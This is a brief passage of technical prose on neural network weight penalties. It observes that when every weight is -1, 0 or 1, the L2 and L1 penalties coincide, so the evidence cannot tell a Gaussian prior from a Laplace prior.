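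This is evidence that a penalty on the weights can strengthen a network's existing bias towards simple functions. However, it cannot distinguish the effects of a Gaussian prior from those of a Laplace prior. When every weight is −1, 0 or 1, $w^2$ equals $|w|$, so the L2 and L1 penalties are identical and both count the nonzero weights.
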